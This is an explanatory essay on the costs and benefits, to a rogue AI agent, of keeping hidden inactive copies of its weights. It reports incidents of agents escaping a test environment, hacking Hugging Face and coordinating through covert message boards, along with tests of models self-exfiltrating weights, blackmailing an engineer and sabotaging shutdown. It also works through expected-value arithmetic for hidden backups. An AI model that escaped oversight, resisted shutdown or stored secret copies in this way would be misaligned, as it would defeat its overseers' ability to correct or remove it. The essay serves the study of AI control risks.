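# What a rogue AI agent gains and loses by keeping inactive copies of its weights

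## What an inactive copy is and what it leaves out

A trained AI model is stored on disk as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model with suitable software and hardware. An inactive copy, or dormant copy, is a stored set of weights that no computer is running, so it is only data. Developers routinely keep such copies as backups because models are expensive to train.

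This section is about copies that the developer did not make and may not know about. A rogue agent is an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks over many steps, with tools such as a command line or a browser) that acts outside the control of its developer and operators. Suppose that such an agent has several instances running on machines it has no right to use, and that defenders find the machines and shut the instances down. If the agent had earlier stored an inactive copy of its weights somewhere else, a person or program could still load the file and start the model again.

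Researchers classify this scenario as loss of control, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent has hidden a copy of its weights, regaining control could take more than switching off the right machines, and how much more depends on what the file contains.

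### The parts of an agent

People often speak of a model copying "itself", which blurs the difference between a model and an agent. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents, described in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. An ordinary program sent the model a prompt containing a goal and the available actions. The model replied with text naming its next action. The program carried out the action on a virtual machine, added the action and its result to the prompt, and sent the longer prompt back. This growing record was the agent's memory of its own work, and the program dropped the earliest entries when the record became too long for the model to take in. For most tasks the researchers also supplied logins, because the agents often failed to open accounts on their own.

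Two of the four agents used the same model, GPT-4, and differed only in the program around it, which let one of them hand subtasks to new sub-agents. The same weights therefore produced two agents with different abilities. None of the four had access to its weights. The program called the model over the internet and the weights stayed with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a complete copy of the agent's virtual machine would not have contained them.

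"Harness" is now the usual word for the software, instructions and saved notes that turn a model into an agent. The table lists the notes separately because they change as the agent works, while the software mostly stays the same.

| Part of an agent | What it contributes | What a weights file holds of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Abilities, knowledge and habits from training | All of it |
| Harness software and instructions | The loop, the tools and the statement of the goal | Nothing, though training may have fitted the model to a particular harness |
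| Saved notes | Plans, findings and unfinished work from the agent's own runs | Nothing, unless later training took them in |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys, tokens and certificates that open accounts and machines | As a rule, nothing usable |
| Hardware | Processors with enough fast memory to run the model | Nothing |

An OpenAI experiment provides some evidence of how much the missing parts matter. It followed an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes running the same weights under two setups. With the harness and instructions from OpenAI's coding product, the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall to less than one percent of the rate under the lightweight instructions the company uses for research. The results are preliminary,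 and OpenAI had designed the product's instructions to restrain the model, so another harness might not have as large an effect. But an agent restarted from stored weights with a different harness may behave quite unlike the one that stored them.

The same incident shows the difference between notes and weights. From May 2026, agents in training runs had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the messages were wiped when the company rebuilt the server in early July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt server by writing messages into folder names. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea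 come to mind more readily. The habit of making a message board had apparently passed into the weights, so a stored copy of that model would keep the habit but not the messages.

The parts also differ in size. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model with six billion parameters fills about 12 gigabytes and one with a trillion fills about two terabytes. The harness and notes may be tiny by comparison. Some agents are little more than text files containing a description of a character and its goals, some instructions, and notes from earlier sessions, which a standard program passes to whatever model is available. A backup of such an agent takes kilobytes. It holds this text, which a weights file lacks, but not the weights, so the agent depends on a company that will serve a model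 to it or on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. It has little reason to store weights itself. Storing weights matters mainly for agents whose model is not public, since nobody could replace a lost file by downloading it again.

### Stored copies and running instances

A running instance is a copy of the model loaded on hardware and processing input. Almost everything worrying about a rogue agent requires a running instance. Kinniment and colleagues gave the standard list of these abilities when they defined "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of an AI system to sustain and spread itself without human help. Such a system can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. An inactive copy can't do any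 of this because it isn't performing any computation.

An inactive copy also learns nothing. The weights of a running instance usually do not change either. The agent learns by adding to its prompt and its notes, and the weights change only if somebody trains the model further. A stored file may therefore be identical to the running model's weights and still lack everything the agent has found out since it started work, such as which machines it can reach, which passwords still work, and which of its plans the defenders have uncovered.

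An inactive copy cannot detect that the last running instance has stopped, and it cannot start itself. A person, another agent or a program that is already running has to load the file on hardware with a working harness.

Kinniment and colleagues' definition does not require a system to be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked. This helps to separate whether a copy exists outside the developer's control from whether an agent started from that copy could pay for its computing and stay running, and evidence on the first question does not settle the second.

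### How real the scenario is

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that researchers had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings. They define persistence as the abilities that would let an AI system keep operating despite attempts to shut it down, such as copying its code and weights to new hardware or fending off people who try to regain control. In at least one laboratory study they cite, a model was given the opportunity to copy weights that the experimenters had presented as its own, and it copied them to new servers. Outside such settings, they wrote, models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computing power. They wrote that a large gap remained between these demonstrations and robust persistence, but that models' skills in software engineering and cybersecurity were still improving.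 They also judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long, because they failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress.

That last judgement looks dated after the Hugging Face incident in July. The agents involved were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI, they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took data, including four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. The agents therefore fitted the definition of rogue agents for more than a week, although they were only looking for the answers to the test.

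From 9 to 13 July, agents stored credentials, attack code and data in someone else's account at an outside storage service, using a login that had already leaked. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. This is the closest thing in the incident to a working backup, since the material sat unused after the earlier agents moved on and later agents then used it. But it consisted of keys and code, it was on OpenAI's own server, and the agents that used it ran on a different model. At most, the episode shows a benefit from leaving credentials behind, and a weights file does not contain credentials.

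OpenAI's account does not mention the agents taking or storing model weights. The models seem to have stayed on OpenAI's hardware while their commands and scripts ran elsewhere. OpenAI reported that the model family's workloads were shut down by 23 July. It then found another version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July. It also moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove the incident. The known inactive copies of this model are therefore OpenAI's own. Securing them makes later theft harder but does not show whether a copy had already left OpenAI's systems.

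*…but have the weights left the server?*, a blog post published soon after the disclosure, argued that OpenAI should have to show independent experts that no escaped copy existed, even though one did not seem very likely. That is a fair demand, and the outside review did not fully meet it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They investigated how the agents had behaved between 26 June and 13 July. Their review therefore excluded 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI and reached some of the company's cloud credentials. Control of that cluster is not the same as access to stored weights, but an outsider asking about weights would want those events examined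 too.

Anthropic's disclosure addresses self-exfiltration more directly. After OpenAI's announcement, the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" or deliberately try to escape its test environment in any of them. This is easier to believe because the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. It is still the company's own account, and an outside review by METR was only under discussion when it appeared.

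One of the three incidents bears on the identity checks that Bengio and colleagues mention. A model called Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish a malicious software package, and a phone number to open the account. It tried several ways of getting money for a number, failed at all of them, and then found an email provider that let it register without paying. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. The agent had got around one registration check and left working code on machines outside its developer's control, although it couldn't raise even a small sum of money. To rent hardware for a large model, it would have to pass harder checks and raise more money.

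No public report appears to describe an agent leaving its own weights outside its developer's control. For the incidents of July 2026, that finding depends mostly on what two companies chose to look for and publish, and an inactive copy would be the easiest kind to miss because it does nothing. The incidents provide even less evidence about whether an agent would try to leave a copy. OpenAI traces the break-in to agents that kept searching for test answers, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. An agent would have a use for a backup only if surviving shutdown served whatever it was working towards, and the investigators did not describe agents acting on that basis in either case.

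People who take the possibility seriously disagree about how much such a copy would be worth. Some think inactive copies are a useful safeguard for the agent, because storing a file costs almost nothing and a single copy that survives a clean-up could be used to restore the agent. Others think they are nearly worthless, because a copy helps the agent only if it stays undiscovered, somebody restarts it, and the model is still worth running by then.

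## The case that inactive copies are cheap insurance

For a rogue agent, keeping an inactive copy is roughly like buying fire insurance. Storing the file costs a little each year and usually brings no return, but the copy matters a great deal if defenders shut down every running instance. Shutting down an instance ends a process and empties the fast memory of the machine it ran on, but it doesn't change a file on a disk somewhere else.

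Most of the support for this view is indirect. It comes from people who asked whether governments could get rid of a dangerous AI system once it had spread, and who concluded that nobody could be sure of removing all of it. If they are right, spending a few dollars a month on inactive copies might give the agent a real chance of coming back.

### The cost of keeping the file

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes that each one takes up:

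file size = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers can store each parameter in two bytes, one byte or half a byte, though the model usually loses some accuracy with fewer bytes. A 119 GB file could hold about 60 billion parameters at two bytes each, 119 billion at one byte or 238 billion at half a byte. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each fills 1.05 TB. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at around 1 TB.

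Several online storage companies raised their monthly prices per terabyte in 2026. Backblaze went from $6 to $6.95 on 1 May. *The Storage Squeeze* (Vervaet, 2026), a post on another storage company's blog, reports that Backblaze's competitor Wasabi went to $7.99 on 1 July. The table multiplies these prices, and Amazon's list prices for its Northern Virginia region, by the size of the file. It leaves out minimum charges and retrieval fees.

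| Service and date of the price | Per TB per month | 119 GB file, per month | 1.05 TB file, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze, until 30 April 2026 | $6.00 | $0.71 | $6.30 |
| Backblaze, from 1 May 2026 | $6.95 | $0.83 | $7.30 |
| Wasabi, from 1 July 2026 | $7.99 | $0.95 | $8.39 |
| Amazon standard storage, 16 September 2026 | $23.00 | $2.74 | $24.15 |
| Amazon deep archive, 16 September 2026 | $0.99 | $0.12 | $1.04 |

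The cheapest option in the table, deep archive, has a minimum charge of 180 days, according to AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page, so the larger file would cost at least about $6 even if the customer deleted it the next day. Customers also pay to retrieve archived data.

AI data centres are buying up the supply of drives, and the shortage has raised prices. Futurism reported in *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices* that average hard drive prices rose by 46 percent between September 2025 and January 2026. Shanklin (2026) reported in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price by 8 September 2026. The fast solid-state drives that companies use have become very expensive. Tom's Hardware, in *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, priced a 30 TB model at $22,600 during the 2026 shortage, or about $750 per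 terabyte. But a stored copy doesn't need a fast drive, and the price of renting space for the 1.05 TB file from Backblaze rose by one dollar a month.

An agent might not even pay for the storage. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used somebody else's storage account, so any bill would have gone to the account's owner.

### The cost of running the same model

A running model must be in the fast memory of AI processors, and whoever rents them pays by the hour even when the model does nothing useful. Eight processors with 180 GB of memory each can hold the 1.05 TB model and leave 390 GB for the text it is working on. One such processor can hold the 119 GB model. Rents vary widely between providers and contracts, but at an assumed $4 an hour per processor, a 720-hour month costs $23,040 for the larger model and $2,880 for the smaller one.

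At Backblaze's current price, a month's rent on the eight processors for the larger model would pay for about 3,200 months of storage, or some 260 years. One hour's rent, $32, would cover more than four months. The rent is an assumption, but even at $1 an hour per processor, running the model would cost nearly 800 times as much as storing it.

These figures show how small the chance of a payout can be before the premium stops being worth paying. Insurance is worth buying when

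p × V > C

where p is the chance that the policy pays out during the year, V is the value of the payout and C is the yearly premium. Storing the larger file at Backblaze costs about $88 a year. Suppose that coming back would be worth $23,040 to the agent after expenses, the same as a month's rent. The copy then pays for itself if p is above 0.38 percent, or roughly one in 260. Here p is the chance that defenders shut down every running instance in a given year, that the copy survives, and that someone gets it working again. An agent that cared a lot about continuing would put V much higher and could accept a much smaller p.

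This is the strongest version of the insurance argument, and a sceptic can accept its arithmetic but dispute the inputs. C includes only the storage bill and leaves out exposure, which is the harm to the agent when defenders find a copy and learn from it. p is the product of several probabilities, any one of which could be close to zero.

Low prices also make it easy to keep more than one copy. Ten copies of the larger model would cost $73 a month. If defenders have a 90 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance that they find all ten is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 percent, so at least one copy survives about 65 percent of the time. That independence is doubtful, because identical files have the same file hash, a short number computed from a file's contents, so a search that finds one copy could also find the rest.

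### Proving that no copy remains

An August 2026 paper by Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest account of why deletion is hard to prove. He starts with the fact that ordinary training produces many copies of the weights, even when nobody tries to hide any. A large training run uses many processors, which hold numerous copies between them, and the company saves checkpoints, or snapshots of the unfinished model, throughout the run.

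A company that wanted to delete the model would have to find every copy and then convince outsiders that it had done so. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" and thinks that convincing outsiders could be infeasible even for a company that had deleted everything. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help, but an attacker might recover weights from the physical traces that a chip gives off as it works. That attacker might be the developer, which has the easiest access to the chips. The government could put the developer under surveillance, but the weights might already have been copied elsewhere.

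Barnett also notes that a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train a leading model, but only a single cluster of a few to run it. Governments that want to prevent training can watch a small number of very large sites. Once the weights exist, they have to watch every cluster big enough to run them. For this reason he wants governments to stop dangerous models from being trained at all, and he considers both developing and releasing such a model almost impossible to reverse.

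Barnett's standard of proof is demanding because he is mainly concerned with rival states that suspect each other of cheating. Investigators pursuing one rogue agent might accept weaker proof. Complete network records showing that nothing the size of the model had left the developer's systems would reassure most people, though not a hostile government. Barnett also argues only that nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Claiming that a copy probably remains would require evidence about the particular case.

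### What full removal would involve

Any copies an agent has left behind create a problem for the people responding. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment stops an AI system from operating freely by cutting off the things it depends on, such as data centres, networks and power, but the system may survive in a dormant state. Threat neutralisation eliminates what is left, and it has to happen before the authorities lift the restrictions. If they reconnect everything too early, the system could start running again and they would largely have to repeat the response.

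Gruetzemacher expects a system working against its responders to prepare for this. In his example, it leaves dormant clones on other people's devices, and these restart when the authorities relax their measures. The restarted system could also draw on lessons from the failed attempt. He concedes that it might run extremely slowly, and that setting up the scheme would take long-term planning and strong hacking or persuasion skills. The example is hypothetical and goes well beyond anything investigators reported from the incidents of July 2026.

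Dormant copies would be so troublesome because looking for them would prolong a harmful emergency response. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into classes by how drastic the response has to be. In Class 0, responders disrupt at most a single data centre. In Class 1, they restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. In Class 2, they shut down infrastructure such as the power supply, which he thinks would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. In the two higher classes, the damage grows with every week that the restrictions stay in place while responders search. The only sure method he offers for dealing with dormant copies is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be almost as sure. He doubts that anyone would choose this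 course unless the damage had already come near to threatening human survival.

Searching for a hidden copy prolongs the disruption and puts pressure on governments to give up early, so the copy could help an agent even while inactive. But responders who can't rule out a copy have to search whether or not one exists. The agent would get this benefit without storing anything, so it isn't a good reason to think that storing a copy is worthwhile.

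In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, looked at the most extreme measures. He considered three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

One option for fighting a rogue AI is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Data centres might survive fairly well, because buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength to a tenth. Other nuclear powers could also mistake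 the explosions for the start of a war. If the AI restored itself from backed-up systems afterwards, Vermeer says, the attack would be extremely counterproductive, because people would have crippled the computers, communications and power that they needed to fight it.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might try to do this through the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. But other computers keep local copies of the records, so most names would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Interfering with the system that routes traffic between networks would require control of most of the largest network companies, many of them foreign. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve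 more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer concludes that all of these methods would at best contain the AI, and that people would still have to eradicate it some other way, without the internet to help them coordinate. An inactive copy doesn't need a connection, so a shutdown would only delay its use.

The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread quickly and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would track it down and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative, and a hunter/killer AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Digital vermin would have no effect on a stored file, which uses no computing power. A hunter/killer AI could delete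 the file if it found it and could get into the machine or account that held it.

Vermeer wrote about running systems, but most of his measures would be even less effective against inactive copies. That supports the insurance view for an AI that has spread worldwide, but it is much less relevant to an agent with a few instances and one backup. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better where defenders can identify specific targets. In a small incident, police who knew about a backup file could ask the storage company to preserve it and then remove it.

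The agreement between these works is also weaker evidence than it seems. Barnett relies on Vermeer's study for the countermeasures, and Gruetzemacher builds on that study and was one of its peer reviewers. All three reason from how computers, networks and governments work, and none reports a trial in which someone let a model copy itself and then tried to remove every copy.

### Models that already have public backups

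If an agent runs on an open-weight model, thousands of people and companies may already have downloaded the same weights, which gives the agent backups it did not have to make. Even if defenders shut down every instance of the agent and deleted every file it had saved, anyone could still download the model. If the hosting platform then removed it, the copies on other people's disks would remain. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread of weights that only a limited group had received, although they would struggle to verify that nobody in the group had passed them on. After a public release, he sees little hope of preventing people from running a model that fits on a small cluster.

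A public copy also doesn't expose the agent, because people keep popular models on disk for many reasons and finding one is not evidence of a rogue agent. An agent would gain almost nothing from storing its own copy of the same file, except some protection if the public downloads disappear. But if the agent has trained its model further, the public file would lack those changes, and the agent would have to store the altered version or do without it.

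These public files are the clearest case of weights that nobody could now remove, but their survival does very little for any particular agent. Most of them sit on disks or are used to run ordinary services. Like any inactive copy, a public file becomes part of a rogue agent only with outside help. A private copy of a secret model would need the same help, but far fewer people would know it existed and so be able to provide it.

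### Criminal networks that came back

No rogue agent is known to have left a copy of its weights, so the nearest observed cases are criminal networks that returned after police took over their servers.

LockBit was a criminal group that supplied other criminals with ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. On 19 February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police forces from several other countries took control of LockBit's website and the systems behind it. Europol counted 34 servers taken down. Five days later the group was running a new dark web site that listed victims. In a statement, its leader said that the police had got in through an out-of-date version of PHP, a programming language for websites, and that his backup servers had escaped because they didn't run PHP. He had good reason to play down the damage, since he was trying to keep his customers.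 Still, the group had clearly kept enough to start again within a week.

The backups did not fully restore the business. In May 2024 the National Crime Agency publicly named the man it believed to be the leader, and reported that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. Some affiliates had presumably stopped trusting a service that the police had infiltrated, and a stored file can't restore that trust.

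Emotet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals, took longer to return. On 27 January 2021, authorities from eight countries announced that they had taken control of its servers, and on 25 April the infected computers uninstalled the program on instructions the police had sent. On 14 November, security researchers noticed that computers infected with a different program, TrickBot, were downloading a new version of Emotet. It had much in common with the old one, so somebody had probably kept the source code. But a backup of the code could not restore the lost network of infected machines, so the operators began a new one on machines that TrickBot already controlled.

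Both cases fit part of the insurance argument. The police seized the running servers, but material kept elsewhere survived and the networks returned. But people rebuilt both networks. LockBit's leader was free and had money from years of ransoms. He also knew, or thought he knew, how the police had got in, so he could change his systems. Emotet's operators had criminal partners who could lend them a working network. The stored material saved these people time, but it would have gone unused without them.

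An agent that has lost its last running instance has nobody to restore it from a stored copy, unless an accomplice, human or software, knows about the copy and can restart it. If an instance survives the clean-up, it could restore the others. But an instance running on hardware the agent controls already has the weights loaded and can copy those instead. The stored file is therefore most valuable when every instance is gone and the agent can't use the file itself.

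## The case that a stored copy is worth little to the agent that left it

Sceptics also start from the gap between storing a file and having someone able to use it. The low cost of storing a backup doesn't show how much the agent gains from it. The agent benefits only if every necessary condition is met, and even rough probabilities show how quickly this reduces the expected benefit.

### A simple model of the value

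The formula below is this reference's own illustration. It does not come from a published study, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

value of a copy = (q × u × a × v) − storage − exposure

| Symbol | Meaning | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that defenders remove every running instance | How many instances there are and how well defenders can trace them |
| u | Chance that the file then stays undiscovered | Whether defenders can recognise the file in storage, for instance by its hash |
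| a | Chance that someone restarts it | Whether anyone who knows about the copy can still reach and run it |
| v | Worth of the restarted agent, as a share of its worth before the removal | How far newer models and defences have overtaken it |

The insurance calculation used a single number, p, for the probability of a payout. This calculation splits p into three parts, q, u and a, and uses v to reduce the size of the payout.

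Suppose the removal has already happened, so q is 1, and u is 0.7, a is 0.2 and v is 0.5. The product is 0.07. The file probably survives the clean-up, but it preserves only 7 percent of what the agent was worth before.

The price of storage hardly affects the result. Suppose the agent was worth $23,040 before the removal, the same sum as the payout in the insurance example, and defenders have an even chance of removing every instance within a year. The expected benefit is 3.5 percent of $23,040, or about $806, and storing the 1.05 TB file for a year costs $88. Free storage would save the agent $88, whereas halving the chance of a restart would reduce the expected benefit by $403. If a is zero, the expected benefit is also zero, and the agent has paid $88 for a file that can only harm it.

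Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This matters most for u. Defenders who have managed to remove every instance have probably seized machines, read logs and found out which accounts the agent used. That makes them more likely to find a file that would ordinarily go unnoticed. Estimating u from ordinary conditions therefore overstates the backup's value in the one situation where the agent needs it.

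Hiding a stored copy from investigators can also make it less likely to be restarted. A copy that nobody knows about is hard to find, but nobody will restart it. An accomplice who knows about the copy makes a restart more likely, but also gives investigators someone to question.

The formula alone doesn't support the sceptics' case, since multiplying enough guesses can make almost any outcome look unlikely. With u at 0.9, a at 0.8 and v at 0.9, the copy keeps 65 percent of the original worth. The sceptics need at least one factor to be small, and they have most reason to think a is, because the agent can't affect it once its last instance has stopped.

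The 7 percent measures the copy's worth to the agent, not its danger to everyone else. If the original agent could have caused a disaster, responders should still worry about a 14 percent chance (0.7 × 0.2) that a weaker version returns.

### What defenders learn from a copy

A stored copy can expose the agent, a risk that is easy to overlook because it does no harm unless someone finds the file. If the model is secret, a copy outside the developer's systems proves that the weights have leaked, which the developer may not have known. The developer can compare the file with its own saved versions to see which one leaked and roughly when. The storage account may also have records of payments and logins that lead to other machines.

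A hidden backup also makes people more suspicious of the agent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers, and a developer can respond to behaviour like that with better containment and training. But if an agent has stored its own weights where its developer can't delete them, investigators will suspect that it expected to be removed and prepared for it. They would then have grounds to search longer and keep restrictions in place.

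The developer already has the same weights, so it learns little from the file itself about how the model behaves. If the agent has trained its model further, however, the altered version would be new to the developer, and researchers could study it in isolation.

How much the agent loses if defenders find the stored copy depends on when they find it. Before a removal, the agent still has running instances to lose, and the file may be the first sign that it is loose. Afterwards, it can lose only its other copies. Suppose defenders have a 30 percent chance of finding the file, and any discovery happens while the agent is running. In the example with an even chance of removal, the copy was worth about $718 after storage costs. That surplus disappears if a discovery costs the agent more than about $2,400, or roughly a tenth of the agent's original worth. A discovery that led defenders to an agent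 they would otherwise have missed would cost it far more.

More copies make it more likely that one survives and also more likely that defenders find one. If each copy independently has a 70 percent chance of staying undiscovered, then with n copies

chance that at least one survives = 1 − 0.3ⁿ

chance that at least one is found = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

In the last column of the table, a stays at 0.2 and v at 0.5, on the assumption that extra copies don't make a restart more likely.

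| Copies | At least one survives | At least one is found | Share of original worth preserved after a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 10.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 10.0% |

Keeping five copies instead of one makes survival almost certain, but it raises the preserved share only from 7 to 10 percent, because extra copies can't push that share above a × v. It also raises the chance that defenders find something from 30 to 83 percent. In the dollar example, the four extra copies add about $343 in expected benefit but cost about $350 to store, so the agent would lose slightly on them even if exposure did it no harm. Extra copies would be worth more if different people held them and each might restart one, but then more people would know about them.

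Discoveries of real copies are not independent, partly because the copies share a file hash. The agent may also have listed every location in its notes or logs, and one seized machine may hold the credentials for several accounts. If there is a 20 percent chance that a single event reveals all the copies, and each copy's overall chance of staying undiscovered is still 70 percent, the chance that at least one of five survives falls from 99.8 to 80 percent. Extra copies cannot raise it above 80 percent. The chance that defenders find at least one copy also falls, to 59 percent, but their chance of finding all five rises from 0.2 to 20 percent.

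### Whose survival a copy would be

So far v has stood for what a restarted model is worth to the agent that stored it, which assumes that the agent gains something when a copy of its weights runs again. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) questions that assumption. The paper is about how the law could hold an AI agent responsible for what it does. To do that, a court would have to know which models, instances and notes make up one agent. The paper defines an agent as whatever collection of parts behaves as if it were pursuing one coherent set of goals.

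One illustration uses identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, they are in effect a single agent, and Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on. A rogue agent and its stored copy might resemble either pair. If they resemble the twins who don't care about each other, the agent gains little by storing the copy, because any benefit goes to a copy it doesn't care about.

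Leaked weights might not count as the agent's escape, for two reasons. First, the agent may consist of more than weights, and may also need its memory, its current context or a group of subagents. Second, its goals may be "indexical", meaning that they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might want to be the one helping the user, and would not care that a copy was helping someone somewhere else.

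The agent's goal therefore matters a great deal, as does whether that goal comes from training or from its instructions. The table applies the argument to stored copies.

| What the agent is after | Where the goal is | What a stored copy does for it |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a task that someone gave it | Instructions and notes | Nothing, unless somebody gives the copy the same task |
| An outcome that it learned to want in training, whoever brings it about | Weights | It helps, but so does any other running instance of the model |
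| Keeping its present values from being trained away | Weights | It helps if the developer is about to change or delete them |
| Achieving something itself | Either | Nothing, unless it counts the copy as itself |

For an agent that cares about outcomes, the closest substitute for a stored copy is often an instance that is already running. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all instances of a model share the same goals, the model has no reason to resist the end of one conversation, because the other instances will carry on. A model in commercial service may have thousands of instances running at once. A hidden copy would matter to it only when the developer was about to retire or retrain it.

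A developer may keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to doing this, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Arbel and colleagues note that this promise can reassure a model only if its weights are what it cares about. If they are, the promise also makes a secret copy less useful, since the developer already keeps one. The secret copy would differ mainly in being outside the developer's control.

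The argument doesn't show that AI agents have indexical goals. An agent could treat every copy of its weights as itself, in which case a stored file would be worth as much to it as the insurance view implies. Philosophers can't settle which kind of agent a given model would be, so researchers have to study how models behave.

### Backups, peers and shutdowns in tests

The closest test of this scenario is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report on a model released in May 2025. In a few fictional scenarios, the model sent an unauthorised copy of its weights to an outside server. It generally did this when its developer was about to retrain it in an extremely harmful way that went against its values, and when the copy would also go to an outside organisation set up to handle such situations. In the published example, the model found evidence that it would be trained for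 military work for the Russian mercenary company Wagner. It made the backup and wrote that it wanted to preserve a version without that training.

Opus 4 was therefore trying to save its values from retraining, and it didn't need the copy to continue its own work. It also sent the file to people who would presumably look after it, which makes a restart more plausible than for a file nobody knows about. But Anthropic admitted that the scenario stretched the limits of plausibility, and described such behaviour as much rarer and harder to elicit than continuing an escape that the model believed had already begun.

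In those other tests, Opus 4 read in its instructions that it had already copied its weights out of Anthropic's systems, and where to find notes on its progress. The model generally continued without asking whether it should. Anthropic attributed this to the model deferring too much to its user, who was supposed to be an earlier instance of itself. If that is right, a restarted copy might well continue its predecessor's project, but only if somebody gave it the earlier notes and instructions.

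Another scenario bears more directly on indexical goals. Opus 4 was working as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that a new AI system would replace it, and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values and was more capable. A model that cared only about results should have accepted such a successor, so this looks like concern for its own continuation. But Anthropic had told the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, and had deliberately left it no options except blackmail and acceptance. A successor with the same values is also still a different model, so the result doesn't show how Opus 4 would regard an exact copy.

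The most direct evidence that copies matter to a model comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports how models behaved when told that their machine was about to shut down. In the first experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The researchers then warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Every model that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, since a model indifferent to copies should behave the same whether or not this one is the last.

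That inference is reasonable, but it rests on one sentence in a prompt, which said that no other copy existed, addressed the model as "you", and said the end would be permanent. Any of these could have prompted the model to act like a character fighting for its life. A better test would compare the warning with a message saying that a backup exists. If the model resisted less after the second message, the backup would be worth something to it.

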